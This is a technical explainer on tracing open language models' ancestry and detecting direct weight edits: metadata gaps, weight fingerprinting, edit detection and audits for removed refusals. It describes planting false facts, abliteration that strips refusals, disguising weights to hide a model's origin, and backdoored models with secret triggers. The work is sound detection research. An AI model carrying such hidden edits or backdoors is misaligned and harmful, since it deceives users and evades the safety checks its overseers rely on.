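Someone who starts at Q can now trace every ancestor. But the tree lists E as a fine-tune of B, just like G, with no sign that someone inserted a false fact into E. Readers can't learn more than this from the current fields unless E's publisher discloses the edit in a tag or the card.

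In practice, each step offers a way to lose part of the chain:

- **B to E:** The publisher of E leaves `base_model` empty, so E appears to be an original model. The publisher might also present E as B itself, much as the PoisonGPT repository imitated EleutherAI's name.
- **E to F:** The publisher of F names B, the well-known model at the root, and E drops out of the tree. Or the training software records only a folder on the publisher's computer.
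- **F and G to M:** The publisher of M lists only G. Researchers can lose a link here as well. When the team behind *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* measured the depth of family trees, it kept only the first parent listed for each merge. If the card listed G first, F would have vanished from that analysis.
- **M to Q:** This link has a good chance of surviving. Hugging Face advises publishers to put quantized copies in a separate repository and link them through `base_model`. But if someone copies Q to another site, the Hugging Face page doesn't go with it.

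Even among openly labeled models, 10a Labs could not identify the original model family for 6.3% of the repositories it studied. Most of these were repackaged copies of models with invented names and no parent listed in their metadata.

Small gaps in the metadata add up over several generations. If, for illustration, each publisher had a 70% chance of naming the right parent, independently of the others, a reader starting at Q would have a 34% chance of tracing the three links through F to E, and a 24% chance of tracing all four links to B. Real chances vary by publisher and type of derivative. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found family trees nearly 40 generations deep, so this example chain is comparatively short.

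When the records give out, an investigator can sometimes recover a missing parent by comparing the weights themselves.

### Labelled and unlabelled edits

Abliterated models are relatively easy to count because publishers often advertise abliteration. The WNYC public-radio story *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that Hugging Face lists over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. The larger number presumably includes repackaged copies, since 10a Labs found only 3,471 originals across all techniques. The growth probably reflects both more editing and wider use of the word "abliterated".

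Knowledge edits have no such common label. The Hub accepts any tag, so a publisher could invent one like "knowledge-edited", but nobody would know to search for it. Searching for the names of editing methods wouldn't help much either, because a model's name need not mention the method, and a search for "ROME" could also return models named after the city. Publishers have little reason to advertise the method when they correct an outdated fact, and good reason to hide it if they plant a false one.

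Nobody knows how many undisclosed edits there are on Hugging Face or any other hub. 10a Labs' totals are neither a minimum nor a maximum for direct edits, because they include fine-tunes but leave out edits unrelated to refusals and most models that don't advertise their lack of refusals. There is no evidence that hidden knowledge edits are common, but the searches so far could not have found them.

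A survey could in principle estimate how many models contain direct edits. Researchers would draw a random sample of models, find each one's true parent and examine the weight difference. Missing and incorrect parent records would make the parents hard to find, and the researchers would also need a test that can tell direct edits from ordinary training. The sample would have to be large. If a perfect test found no edits in 1,000 randomly chosen models, a standard statistical rule would let the researchers be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of all models contained one. Hugging Face has some 3.27 million models, so nearly 10,000 could still be edited.

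## Working out a model's ancestry from its weights

An investigator who can't rely on a model's page can compare the model's weights with those of possible ancestors. This works because separate training runs produce unrelated weights, while most further training of an existing model changes its weights only slightly.

### Why related models have similar weights

Training starts from random numbers, and two long lists of independent random numbers have a cosine similarity close to zero. This similarity is typically about one divided by the square root of the length, or 0.0001 for two matrices with 58.7 million entries each.

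Separate training runs end with different weights even when they use nearly the same text. Ritch compared two runs of Pythia-410M, a small research model. Both started from the same weights, and their training texts differed mainly in that one had duplicates removed. On the *Spanner* scale, where unrelated models are about 1.57 apart, the distance between the runs was 0.38 after 512 steps, 1.46 after 4,000 and 1.55 at the end.

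Fine-tuning usually changes the weights much less. Ritch found that in a typical matrix of the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, the change from the base model is about 9% as large as the original weights. If that change is at right angles to the original weights, the two models' weights have a cosine similarity of 0.996.

### Comparing the weights directly

The simplest test joins each model's weights into one long vector and computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors. HuRef, an early fingerprinting method, uses this as one of its two measures. The test works well for light fine-tunes but becomes less reliable after heavy training. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several models with Llama-2-7B. Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned on 370 million tokens, scored 0.9985. CodeLlama, which Meta trained on another 500 billion tokens, scored 0.69, below the paper's 0.8 threshold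 for a match.

A cruder measure worked better on CodeLlama. It calculates the standard deviation of the attention weights in each layer, from first to last, and correlates the resulting curves for the two models. CodeLlama's curve had a correlation of 0.948 with Llama-2-7B's.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, ran a broader comparison on the set of 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs that Ritch later reused. The related pairs came in groups of ten, one for each kind of modification. The table gives the share of related pairs that each method found at a false-positive rate of 1%:

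| Method | Fine-tuning | Continued pretraining | Pruning | All 60 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of all weights (HuRef) | 50% | 60% | 10% | 43% |
| Rearrangement-proof terms (HuRef) | 100% | 50% | 80% | 87% |
| Layer-by-layer spread curves | 100% | 30% | 40% | 75% |
| Internal vectors on shared text (REEF) | 100% | 20% | 0% | 30% |
| Matrix alignment (AWM) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Continued pretraining is further training on large amounts of text, up to 5.5 trillion tokens in this set, and pruning removes parts of a model. Most methods do well on ordinary fine-tunes but fail after these heavier changes. The 50% for plain cosine on fine-tunes is surprising because Tong and colleagues got scores of at least 0.998 for models in the same group, including Vicuna. The two teams may have handled changes such as added vocabulary differently.

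REEF mostly fails because it finds unrelated models too similar. Unrelated pairs scored 42% to 47% on average, and some scored above 95%.

### Weights that someone has rearranged

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can rearrange or rescale its weights without changing what it does. Suppose a model multiplies an input by 2 in one hidden unit and by 3 in another, then adds 5 times the first result to 1 times the second. The output is 5×2 + 1×3 = 13 times the input. Swapping the two hidden units gives 1×3 + 5×2, which is also 13. Doubling the 2 and halving the 5 gives 2.5×4 + 1×3, which is 13 again. Both changes alter the weight matrices but leave their product the same.

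In a real model, the doubling trick works only with some activation functions, the simple nonlinear steps between matrices. Swapping always works, and it makes a direct comparison fail. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) shuffled the hidden units in fine-tunes of four models with seven or eight billion weights. The cosine similarity between each fine-tune and its base fell by more than 93%. Their own score compares products of matrices, so the shuffling did not change it.

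GhostSpec applies the same idea to the attention matrices. In *Ghost in the Transformer*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) multiply attention matrices together in ways that cancel such rearrangements, then compare the singular values of the products. Rotating a matrix's coordinates also leaves its singular values unchanged. The team reports that the method still works after models are fine-tuned, pruned, expanded or deliberately disguised. But singular values don't capture the directions of a matrix's rank-one pieces, only their sizes, so two quite different matrices can have the same singular values.

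AWM tries to undo the rearrangement. It starts with the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, and keeps only the tokens that both models share. A matching algorithm pairs each coordinate of one model's embeddings with the most similar coordinate of the other's, allowing for flipped signs. AWM then applies this pairing to the attention matrices and compares them using a measure that ignores rotation and scaling. The calculation takes less than 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

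No unrelated pair scored above 1.5% on AWM's scale, while ordinary fine-tunes of Llama-2 scored between 96.6% and 99.99%. The perfect result in the table calls for some caution because Zeng and colleagues assembled the test set themselves. Ritch also thinks one of the test set's labels is wrong, because it lists Qwen2.5-7B as the parent of an NVIDIA model whose own page gives a much smaller parent.

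Speed matters when searching a whole hub, since 1,000 models form 499,500 pairs. For models with eight billion weights, Ritch estimates that AWM would take 86 days to compare every pair and cost about $3,700. *Spanner* would take 17 hours and cost $30, because it condenses each model once and then compares the condensed versions.

### The Pangu dispute

A similarity score means little unless we know how unrelated models score. In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI used spread curves to argue that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Bin Adil and Aamir report that the two models' curves had a correlation of 0.927. Huawei denied the claim, and the repository containing the analysis went offline. The dispute continued in the international press, but no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

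All language models have somewhat similar curves, so Pangu's correlation of 0.927 is weaker evidence than it sounds. It still looked suspicious because, in HonestAGI's own data, unrelated pairs scored roughly 0.3 to 0.7 and derived pairs scored above 0.9.

Tong and colleagues' experiments make it look less conclusive. They trained small 12-layer models from different random starting weights on the same web text. After further training on children's stories, one of them had a correlation of 0.950 with a model it did not descend from. A true descendant with further training on computer code scored only 0.489. These models were far smaller than Pangu, so the results don't settle who was right, but they suggest that the curves partly reflect training data and that the background should include unrelated models with similar designs and training data.

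The number of independently trained models in the background also matters. Thakur and Khoury compared Llama-2-7B with seven such models of the same shape, and none scored above 0.0004. Two chat fine-tunes scored at least 0.995 and CodeLlama scored 0.336, far above all seven. But an unrelated model would have a one in eight chance of outscoring all seven if it were equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Meeting the usual 1% standard would require at least 99 independently trained models, which may not exist for a given design.

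### Exact tests and traces of initialization

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) gets around the shortage of unrelated models by making artificial ones. Before training, the hidden units in a layer are interchangeable, so shuffling them gives a starting model that was just as likely as the real one. If two models are independent, their units should match no better in the original order than after a random shuffle, and the original order has only a 1% chance of matching better than all of 99 shuffled copies.

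The paper reports that this approach correctly identified every related pair among the 210 possible pairs of 21 open models. The calculation is valid regardless of the models' training data, but it relies on assumptions about their architecture and training. For models whose publisher may have disguised the weights, the paper proposes a second test that matches internal activations. Its results behave like exact probabilities in practice, but this is not mathematically guaranteed.

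Tong and colleagues look for traces of the random starting weights. Even an untrained model gives some outputs higher scores than others when it receives random input, and which outputs score higher depends on the starting weights. SeedPrints feeds about 10,000 random sequences to two models, finds the outputs that both consistently rank lowest, and checks whether the scores of these outputs rise and fall together across the inputs. The correlation that remains after training is tiny, about 0.006 in one experiment, but with so many inputs it is still distinguishable from chance.

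In experiments with small models, SeedPrints linked each trained model to its own starting weights and to none of the others. It also linked CodeLlama to Llama-2-7B, with a 0.2% probability that the match was due to chance. It has no clear advantage in everyday cases. On a benchmark of 58 models that included fine-tunes, merges and quantized copies, its AUROC was 0.992, compared with 0.995 for spread curves and 0.994 for HuRef's rearrangement-proof terms.

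### Testing a model through its answers

Some derivatives are available only as an online service, so nobody outside the company can examine their weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that needs only the models' responses. It sends the suspected derivative and the possible parent the same random prompts and counts how often they give the same next token. It avoids prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue the same way.

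The test also measures how often the suspect agrees with unrelated control models. It reports a relationship only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control. On two collections totalling more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the relationships it reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of those that existed. None of these models had more than four billion weights.

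In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reran the test on newer models. The test found 91.25% of 160 related pairs, and 99.32% of its positive results were correct. That works out to 146 related pairs found and one false alarm among 2,400 unrelated pairs.

Nikolić and colleagues assume that the suspect's publisher isn't trying to evade the test, for example by adding noise to the answers. *Stemma* (2026), a newer test, makes the same assumption. Models that learned from similar data can also give similar answers without being related. When Ritch applied PhyloLM, another method based on answers, unrelated models from the same company looked much closer than unrelated models from different companies. *Spanner*, which uses only the weights, gave both groups the same median distance.

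If a distilled student model starts from fresh weights, no comparison of weights can link it to its teacher. Thakur and Khoury trained such students and found that their lineage scores were about 0.002, the same as for unrelated models. If someone distilled E into a new model, the student might learn that Singapore is the capital of Malaysia, yet its weights would show no link to E or B. Many distilled models start from an existing model, in which case comparing weights identifies the starting model but not the teacher.

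### Which model came first

Most of these scores are the same whichever model comes first, so they don't show which one is the parent. Horwitz and colleagues proposed a method, MoTHer, that uses a property of the weights that changes steadily during training. They found that the number of extreme values tends to grow during a model's original, general training and shrink during fine-tuning. They measure this with kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest.

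MoTHer reconstructs a family tree in four steps:

1. It measures the distance between every two models and separates them into families.
2. Within each family, it treats short distances as likely parent-child links. In a test tree of 21 models, distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between two models.
3. It compares kurtosis for each possible link and adds a penalty to links that run the wrong way. The penalty is 0.3 times the average distance, so a very short distance can outweigh it.
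4. It chooses the set of links with the lowest total that connects every model to a single root.

For LoRA fine-tunes, the rank of the weight difference replaces the ordinary distance. Someone must also specify whether each model has had general training or fine-tuning, because kurtosis moves in opposite directions in the two cases. Each model in the tree has only one parent, so a merge such as M doesn't fit. The kurtosis rule comes from observing training, so there is no particular reason to expect it to work for E, whose publisher calculated the change directly.

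Li and colleagues infer direction from a third model in the same family, which they call a witness. Suppose B has two fine-tunes, G and H, whose training moved the weights by equal amounts in perpendicular directions:

```
B = (0, 0)     G = (1, 0)     H = (0, 1)

Seen from B:   G lies along (1, 0),   H along (0, 1)    cosine 0
Seen from G:   B lies along (−1, 0),  H along (−1, 1)   cosine 0.71
```

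The weight differences between a parent and its two children point in unrelated directions. If the differences are measured from one child instead, those to the parent and to the sibling both include reversing that child's own training, so they point partly the same way. Given B and G, with H as the witness, the method names B as the parent because the cosine between the directions from B to the other two models is lower than the corresponding cosine for G.

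The method identified the parent correctly in 95.3% of decisions on 176 language models from 16 families. A variant that compares only the main directions of each weight difference identified the original model in all 16 families. Distinguishing parent-child pairs from sibling pairs was harder, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%. The team took the correct answers from Hugging Face metadata, which Hugging Face does not verify, so any wrong labels would distort these figures.

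Training produced all the descendants in that test, and a small direct edit would give a weaker signal. If E's edit moves the weights a tenth as far as G's training does, E is at (0.1, 0). With a witness at (0, 1), the cosine is still 0 from B but only 0.10 from E. B and E are identical in the matrices that the edit did not change, so those matrices give no direction to measure.

Weight comparisons can also reveal wrong labels on a hub. Ritch checked 101 parent labels on Hugging Face and found two models that looked unrelated to their listed parents. Others were related to the listed parent but much closer to another model. Eight models that listed Qwen3-1.7B as their parent differed from it by 9.5%, but from Qwen3-1.7B's base model by only 0.09%. Ritch does not call the labels incorrect.

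A check like this can only point to a model that the investigator has. If E has disappeared from the hub, B may be the closest match for F, and a page that names B as F's parent will seem accurate. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider the same problem when someone deliberately passes off a grandparent as the parent. They propose testing whether the weight difference accounts for what the child forgot or changed. This requires a trusted authority that holds extra evidence, such as the claimed parent's starting weights.

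### How modelDNA reaches a verdict

Bin Adil and Aamir published modelDNA in July 2026 because most earlier methods existed only as research code, and someone had to redo the analysis by hand for each dispute. Their tool takes the name of a model on Hugging Face and compares that model with 37 well-known base models.

The program downloads only the parts of a model it needs. It can find them because model files begin with a header that gives the position of every matrix. From each matrix it reads 32 blocks of 16,384 weights, about 524,000 in all. It calculates the blocks' positions from the matrix's role, layer and size, so it always reads the same places in two models of the same shape. For a model with seven billion weights, it downloads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes, and the whole process takes roughly two minutes on an ordinary computer.

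The program then compares four kinds of evidence:

- the spread curves of the attention and feed-forward matrices
- the short vectors that scale or shift values between matrices
- the cosine similarity of the sampled weights
- the 32 largest singular values of matrices in every fourth layer

A formula combines these kinds of evidence into a probability that the models are related. If one kind is missing, the program fills in the average for unrelated pairs, which makes an incomplete comparison less likely to lead to an accusation. The program reports a relationship at a probability of 0.90 or more. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it abstains and labels the evidence suggestive but not conclusive. It also does not choose between two parents from the same family if their probabilities are within 0.03 of each other. The program shows each score alongside the range for unrelated pairs, a choice that Bin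 Adil and Aamir trace to the Pangu dispute.

The test covered 15 models whose publishers had documented the parent somewhere other than the hub's metadata field. For 13 of these, the tool picked the correct parent from eight candidates. None of 107 unrelated pairs reached 0.90. The tool was not expected to resolve the remaining two models. It found no match for one, which had extra layers, and abstained on the other because it was a quantized copy in a format the tool can't fully read.

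The benchmark is very small. Even if the 13 models were a random sample, a perfect result would be compatible with a true success rate of about 79%. Finding no false alarms in 107 pairs is compatible with a false-positive rate of nearly 3%, and the pairs reuse the same few models. Bin Adil and Aamir say the result means "no errors at this scale". They also write that no score fell in the range for abstaining, but the highest score they give for an unrelated pair, 0.66, is in that range.

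### Recovering the proportions of a merge

Because modelDNA samples the same positions in every model of the same shape, it can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merge. Suppose an investigator has three sampled weights from each of F, G and M, written here as whole numbers:

```
       Sampled weights        After subtracting G
F      104    200    302        4    −4     2
G      100    204    300        0     0     0
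M      102    202    301        2    −2     1
```

The two shares must add up to one, so if F's share is a, G's is 1 − a. The best a is the one that brings a times F's row on the right as close as possible to M's row, measured by the sum of squared errors:

```
a = (4×2 + (−4)×(−2) + 2×1) / (4² + (−4)² + 2²)
  = 18 / 36
  = 0.5
```

F and G each contributed half. If rounding had changed M's last weight from 301 to 302, the answer would be 20/36, or 0.56. With hundreds of thousands of samples, such errors mostly cancel out.

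The method works because the shares must add up to one. The raw weights of F and G are almost the same, so a fit without this rule has little basis for separating them, and Bin Adil and Aamir found that its results were mostly noise. With the rule, the program can subtract what the parents have in common and work with their differences, which usually point in unrelated directions.

They tested this on merges whose makers had published the recipe. For NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, a merge of two Mistral fine-tunes, the program estimated overall shares of 0.644 and 0.356. The recipe used different proportions in different layers, and the program's layer-by-layer estimates for the attention matrices followed the published curve almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.999. For Monarch-7B, made from three parents, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, compared with published figures of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30.

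The program still did not confirm that Monarch is a merge. It confirms a merge only if the mixture removes at least 30% of the error left by the best single parent. An ordinary fine-tune can reach about 25% by chance when the program models it as a mixture with an extra relative. NeuralPipe reached 78%, but Monarch reached only 22%, partly because its maker used DARE, which makes random choices that add noise.

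The investigator also has to supply the right candidates. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch alone, and the program gave Monarch a share of 1.000 when it was on the list. When the list held only older ancestors, the program gave one grandparent a share of 0.44, which does not describe how anyone made the model. An investigator studying M could run into the same problem if F had disappeared from the hub.

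### Cisco's test of Nemotron and Qwen

Companies have begun to offer similar tools, such as Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, which combines five measurements of the weights, including direct cosine similarity and how the size of the weights varies from layer to layer. On Cisco's own benchmark of 111 model pairs, the kit got four wrong, all involving extreme changes such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to 4.

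In August 2026 Cisco and another company, VAIL, tested their own tools on NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Cisco's tool compares weights, while VAIL's compares how models respond to fixed inputs. NVIDIA's documentation describes some Nemotron models as built on Alibaba's Qwen, some on Meta's Llama and some on NVIDIA's own weights. In *Models don’t have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked at which models each tool placed closest to each Nemotron.

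| Share of Qwen models among the nearest neighbours | Cisco | VAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron models built on Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron models built on NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Nemotron models built on Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both tools ranked the groups in the order expected from the documentation. VAIL's tool also placed NVIDIA's own models closer to Qwen than expected, perhaps because NVIDIA used Qwen models to generate some of its training data. The study can't rule out other explanations, such as differences between the two catalogues.

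Cisco was testing its own product on models whose ancestry was already public, and the test was fairly undemanding. The 20.9% figure covers each model's 15 nearest neighbours, so about three of them were Qwen models. The study doesn't report how often the nearest neighbour was the true parent. Chang and colleagues describe the results as consistent with the documented ancestry and do not treat similarity as proof of it.

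### Why an edited model looks like its parent

A good ancestry test ignores small weight changes so that it can still identify a model's ancestor after fine-tuning. This means a direct weight edit also barely affects its result. In the earlier idealized example, abliteration removes one of 4,096 equally strong directions from a matrix, and the edited matrix has a cosine similarity of 0.9999 with the original.

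A knowledge edit can be even harder to detect, since it may change only one matrix. If E's edit changed that matrix by 10% of its size, which would be a large edit, the matrix's cosine similarity with B's version would be about 0.995. In a 32-layer model where the matching matrices in the other 31 layers are identical, the average similarity would be 0.9998. The change is too small to affect a score designed to separate families, even though modelDNA's sampled blocks would include some of the changed entries, because a rank-one edit can change every entry of a matrix.

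Bin Adil and Aamir encountered this with an ordinary fine-tune, Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, which also has a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with its parent, Llama-2-7B. The program identified the parent correctly but labelled the model a quantized copy, because the two files used different number formats and the weights had hardly changed. They conclude that telling such cases apart requires examining the weight difference itself.

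B and E are therefore practically the same model under any of these tests, and F looks like a descendant of both. Tracing F to B identifies which weights to subtract from F's to look for an edit, but it can't settle whether anyone made one.

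## Finding an edit in the weights

Once an investigator knows that F descends from B and has a trusted copy of B, they can start looking for an edit by subtracting each of B's matrices from the matching matrix in F. They then split each difference, ΔW, into rank-one pieces. A low-rank edit should show up as one or a few unusually large pieces. Without a trusted copy, the investigator has to look for the edit in F's weights alone, which works for fewer editing methods.

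If E is available, the edit is easy to find by comparing E with B. A ROME edit changes one matrix and leaves every other matrix identical to B's, a pattern that ordinary training would hardly ever produce. The edit is harder to find in F because later training has changed the other matrices too.

### The share of the difference in one direction

Several of these tests look at how much of ΔW's energy is in its largest piece. The energy of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries, which equals the sum of its squared singular values. If σ₁ is the largest singular value, the share is:

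```
share = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + ...)
```

A rank-one edit on its own has a share of 1, and later training lowers that share. Suppose E's edit to a matrix has size 3, where size is the square root of energy, and the training that produced F and G adds changes of size 4 in each case, spread thinly over many directions. Merging then halves everything M inherits.

| Model | Energy of the edit | Energy of the training changes | Edit's share |
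|---|---|---|---|
| E | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| F | 9 | 16 | 36% |
| M, an equal merge of F and G | 2.25 | 4 + 4 | 22% |
| M merged equally with another clean fine-tune | 0.56 | 1 + 1 + 4 | 9% |

This arithmetic assumes that the edit and the changes from each fine-tune are at right angles to one another, so their energies add. It also assumes that the edit is still the largest single piece. The shares would be different if training partly reversed the edit or had a strong direction of its own.

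Rounding lowers the share further. In the cases described earlier, fine-tuning changed a matrix by about 9% of its size, and 4-bit rounding changed it by about 6%. If the 9% corresponds to size 4 in this example, the rounding error has size 2.8, and the edit's share in Q is about 12%.

Even when the edit's share is low, comparing the largest piece with the next largest may reveal it. If M's training changes were random noise in one of the 4,096-by-14,336 matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, the largest piece of that noise would have a size of only about 0.07. The edit's piece, at 1.5, would be more than 20 times as large. But real training changes are not random noise, and they can include large pieces of their own.

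### What the largest pieces do

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, found that the largest pieces of ΔW often correspond to behaviour that a model acquired in fine-tuning. Their method, WeightWatch, examines the attention output matrix and the second feed-forward matrix in each layer, both of which write into the model's internal vectors. It takes the columns of the 20 largest pieces from each matrix and records how closely the internal vectors align with each column while the model processes ordinary conversations. It then flags any text that pushes the alignment outside the usual range.

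The main test used models trained to comply with harmful requests whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. In eight of nine setups, WeightWatch flagged at least 93% of the responses to triggered prompts, with false alarms on less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In the ninth, it flagged 67%. That model's trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary conversations, and WeightWatch did much better when the researchers repeated the test with other triggers. For three models trained to forget certain topics, it flagged between 36% and 95% of responses about those topics.

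The same directions can help someone who doesn't know what to look for. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the official chat versions of OLMo, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, and had another AI model summarize the conversations that aligned most strongly with each direction. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions, one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. In a follow-up test with prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its responses, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

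This approach would work for E's edit only if some of the conversations were about Malaysia, because WeightWatch reveals only behaviour that the sampled text triggers. These experiments also used models changed by training, not by direct edits. They show that an investigator can learn something about a large piece of ΔW by running the model, but also that such a piece can come from ordinary training.

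### A two-signal audit for missing refusals

In July 2026, Hurtado published an audit that combines two measurements, one of the model's weights and one of its internal vectors. The first, weight energy, is the share defined above, averaged over the attention output and second feed-forward matrices in the middle third of the layers. The second, the activation gap, measures whether the model still responds differently to harmful and harmless requests.

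To calculate the activation gap, the auditor runs 500 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts through the trusted reference. The prompts in each pair start with the same verb and are about similar topics. The difference between the average internal vectors for the harmful and harmless prompts gives a refusal direction in each middle layer. The auditor then measures how far apart the two groups are along these directions in both models and divides the suspect's result by the reference's.

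Suppose the harmful prompts average 8 along the refusal direction in B and the harmless ones average 2, a gap of 6. If the averages in a suspected derivative are 3 and 1.5, its gap is 1.5, and the ratio of its gap to B's is 0.25. A ratio near 1 means the original separation is intact, and a ratio near 0 means it has largely disappeared.

Each measurement misses cases that the other can catch. The activation gap is measured along one direction per layer, so it can miss an edit that removes refusals along several directions, as Heretic does. It can also miss changes in reasoning models, because whether they refuse may be determined while they write out their reasoning, after the audit takes its measurement. In both cases the weight differences are still low-rank, so the weight energy stays high.

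But the weight energy is also high for many harmless changes and for edits that strengthen refusals. The activation gap helps tell these apart from abliteration. For example, the ratio was about 0.99 in the model that kept refusing after Hurtado removed a direction perpendicular to the refusal direction.

The audit expresses each measurement as standard deviations from a reference group's average, reverses the sign of the activation gap and adds the two to get a score. Hurtado tested this score on 57 uncensored checkpoints and 37 benign ones from the Qwen, DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The benign checkpoints were 26 fine-tunes, 9 merges and 2 instruction-tuned models.

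The combined score had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the weight energy and 0.84 for the activation gap. With a threshold chosen using the whole collection, the audit missed 4 of the 57 uncensored models and wrongly flagged 5 of the 37 benign ones. All four misses were ordinary abliterated models, not the Heretic or reasoning models that the activation gap performs poorly on.

In a harder test, the threshold was set without one family of models and then applied to that family. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of uncensored models that were flagged and the share of benign models that were passed.

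| Test | Uncensored models flagged | Benign models flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 90% | 11% | 0.89 |
| Weight energy alone | 72% | 11% | 0.81 |
| Activation gap alone | 83% | 27% | 0.78 |

The 90% rate corresponds to about six missed models, so the count of four misses applies only to the threshold set on the whole collection. The rates are imprecise because there are so few models. The 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from 3% to 22%.

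The audit tests for missing refusals, which are an imperfect sign of a direct edit. Hurtado calls the 57 models abliterations, but the selection rule also admitted models that publishers had uncensored by fine-tuning. The audit gave no verdict on another 14 models because they still refused harmful requests, though someone may have edited them. When Hurtado fully fine-tuned six Qwen models, the weight energy stayed high as they lost their refusals, although nobody had edited them directly.

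This audit would probably miss a knowledge edit like E's. The edit's effect on refusals should be negligible, so the activation gap would stay near 1, and averaging would dilute its weight energy. In a model with 32 layers, the audit averages over 24 matrices. If the edited matrix has a share of 36% and the rest have 5% each, the average is about 6%. An investigator looking for a knowledge edit should examine each matrix separately, but the more matrices they check, the more likely one is to look suspicious by chance.

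### Looking for missing refusals without a reference

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) presents a scanner that uses only a model's internal vectors. For each of three safety concepts, it runs 16 pairs of prompts, such as how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. It then measures how many standard deviations separate the vectors for the two groups of prompts. A separation above 3.5 passes, and one below 2.0 counts as critical. The scan takes 10 to 40 seconds per model and needs no reference copy. An optional second check compares the direction and size of the separation with those of a clean copy.

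Messenger tested the scanner on 14 models. When each model was classified using thresholds set from the other 13, the scanner got 10 of the 14 right. The measurements were noisy because there were few prompts. For 26 of the 42 combinations of model and concept, the confidence interval included the passing threshold.

One of the four errors was an abliterated Gemma-2-9B. It complied with all 20 harmful test requests, but its separation was 4.54, almost the same as the original's 4.66. The edit turned the direction that separates the two groups of prompts without bringing them closer together. Messenger counts this model as caught by the second check, which requires a direction similarity of at least 0.8 and a change in separation of no more than 20%. But the reported averages, 0.83 and about 15%, meet both requirements. The similarity fell to 0.70 in some middle layers, so the verdict seems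 to depend on which layers the auditor examines.

Neither check caught DarkIdol, an uncensored fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B that complied with 97% of the requests. The model still separated harmful from harmless prompts by 5.45 standard deviations, in much the same direction as before. A model can apparently still distinguish harmful requests internally after training has stopped it from refusing them.

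The official release of Mistral-7B-Instruct had the opposite result. Its separation of 1.39 was in the critical range, and it complied with 95% of the requests. That is a useful safety warning but would be a false alarm for anyone looking for edits. A scan without a reference can't show whether someone removed a model's refusals or its developer never trained it to refuse much.

Using a reference made a large difference when Hurtado ran this scanner on the larger collection. The first check found 35% of the uncensored models and the second found 42%. The activation gap, which also uses a reference but calculates the comparison differently, found 83%.

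Scanning internal vectors may still be useful for quantized copies, where rounding errors make up much of ΔW. For Llama-3.1-8B, Messenger found that rounding to 4 bits changed the separation by at most 4.4%.

### Recovering the edited fact from the weight difference

ΔW can reveal the subject of a knowledge edit as well as its existence. In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) recovered the subjects of edits from the weights before and after editing. They studied this as a privacy risk. If a company edits a model to remove someone's phone number and then publishes the new weights, anyone who also has the old weights can use the difference to find out whose number it was.

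Their method partly reverses the ROME formula given earlier. Multiplying the edit by C, which describes the keys in ordinary text, cancels C⁻¹:

```
ΔW C = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ C = Λkᵀ
```

The row is now k, the subject's key. In the earlier two-by-two example, where ordinary text favoured the direction (0.6, 0.8), the edited key was (1, 0) but the edit's row pointed along (1, −0.64). Multiplying by C recovers the key's direction:

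```
                4.24   4.32
(1, −0.64)  ×                 ≈  (1.48, 0)
                4.32   6.76
```

The investigator then runs the original model on a list of possible subjects, records the key for each and looks for the one that best matches the row recovered from E's edit. If the list includes Malaysia, its key should match. The wording of the prompt matters little, because the key depends mainly on the subject.

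For a batch of edits, the rank of ΔW normally equals the number of edited facts. When it does, the rows of ΔW C span the same space as the edited keys, and the investigator ranks the subjects by how much of each subject's key lies in that space.

Sun and colleagues tested this on GPT-J, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using MEMIT or AlphaEdit to edit batches of 10, 50 and 100 facts. The method found between 93% and 100% of the edited subjects on average. A simpler method, which compared only the outputs of the two models, did nearly as well for some small batches but found as few as 43% of the subjects in batches of 100. An investigator without the original C can estimate it, and for MEMIT about 100 text samples were enough.

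Finding out what the edit changed about a subject is harder. The team inserted each subject into many possible prompts and ranked the prompts by how much editing had reduced the model's uncertainty about the next word. For MEMIT edits from CounterFact, the correct prompt ranked first in 35% to 57% of cases and in the top 20 in at least 94%. On zsRE, the correct prompt ranked first in only 4% to 40% of cases. Once an investigator has the subject and the prompt, running the prompt on B and E reveals the old answer and the new one.

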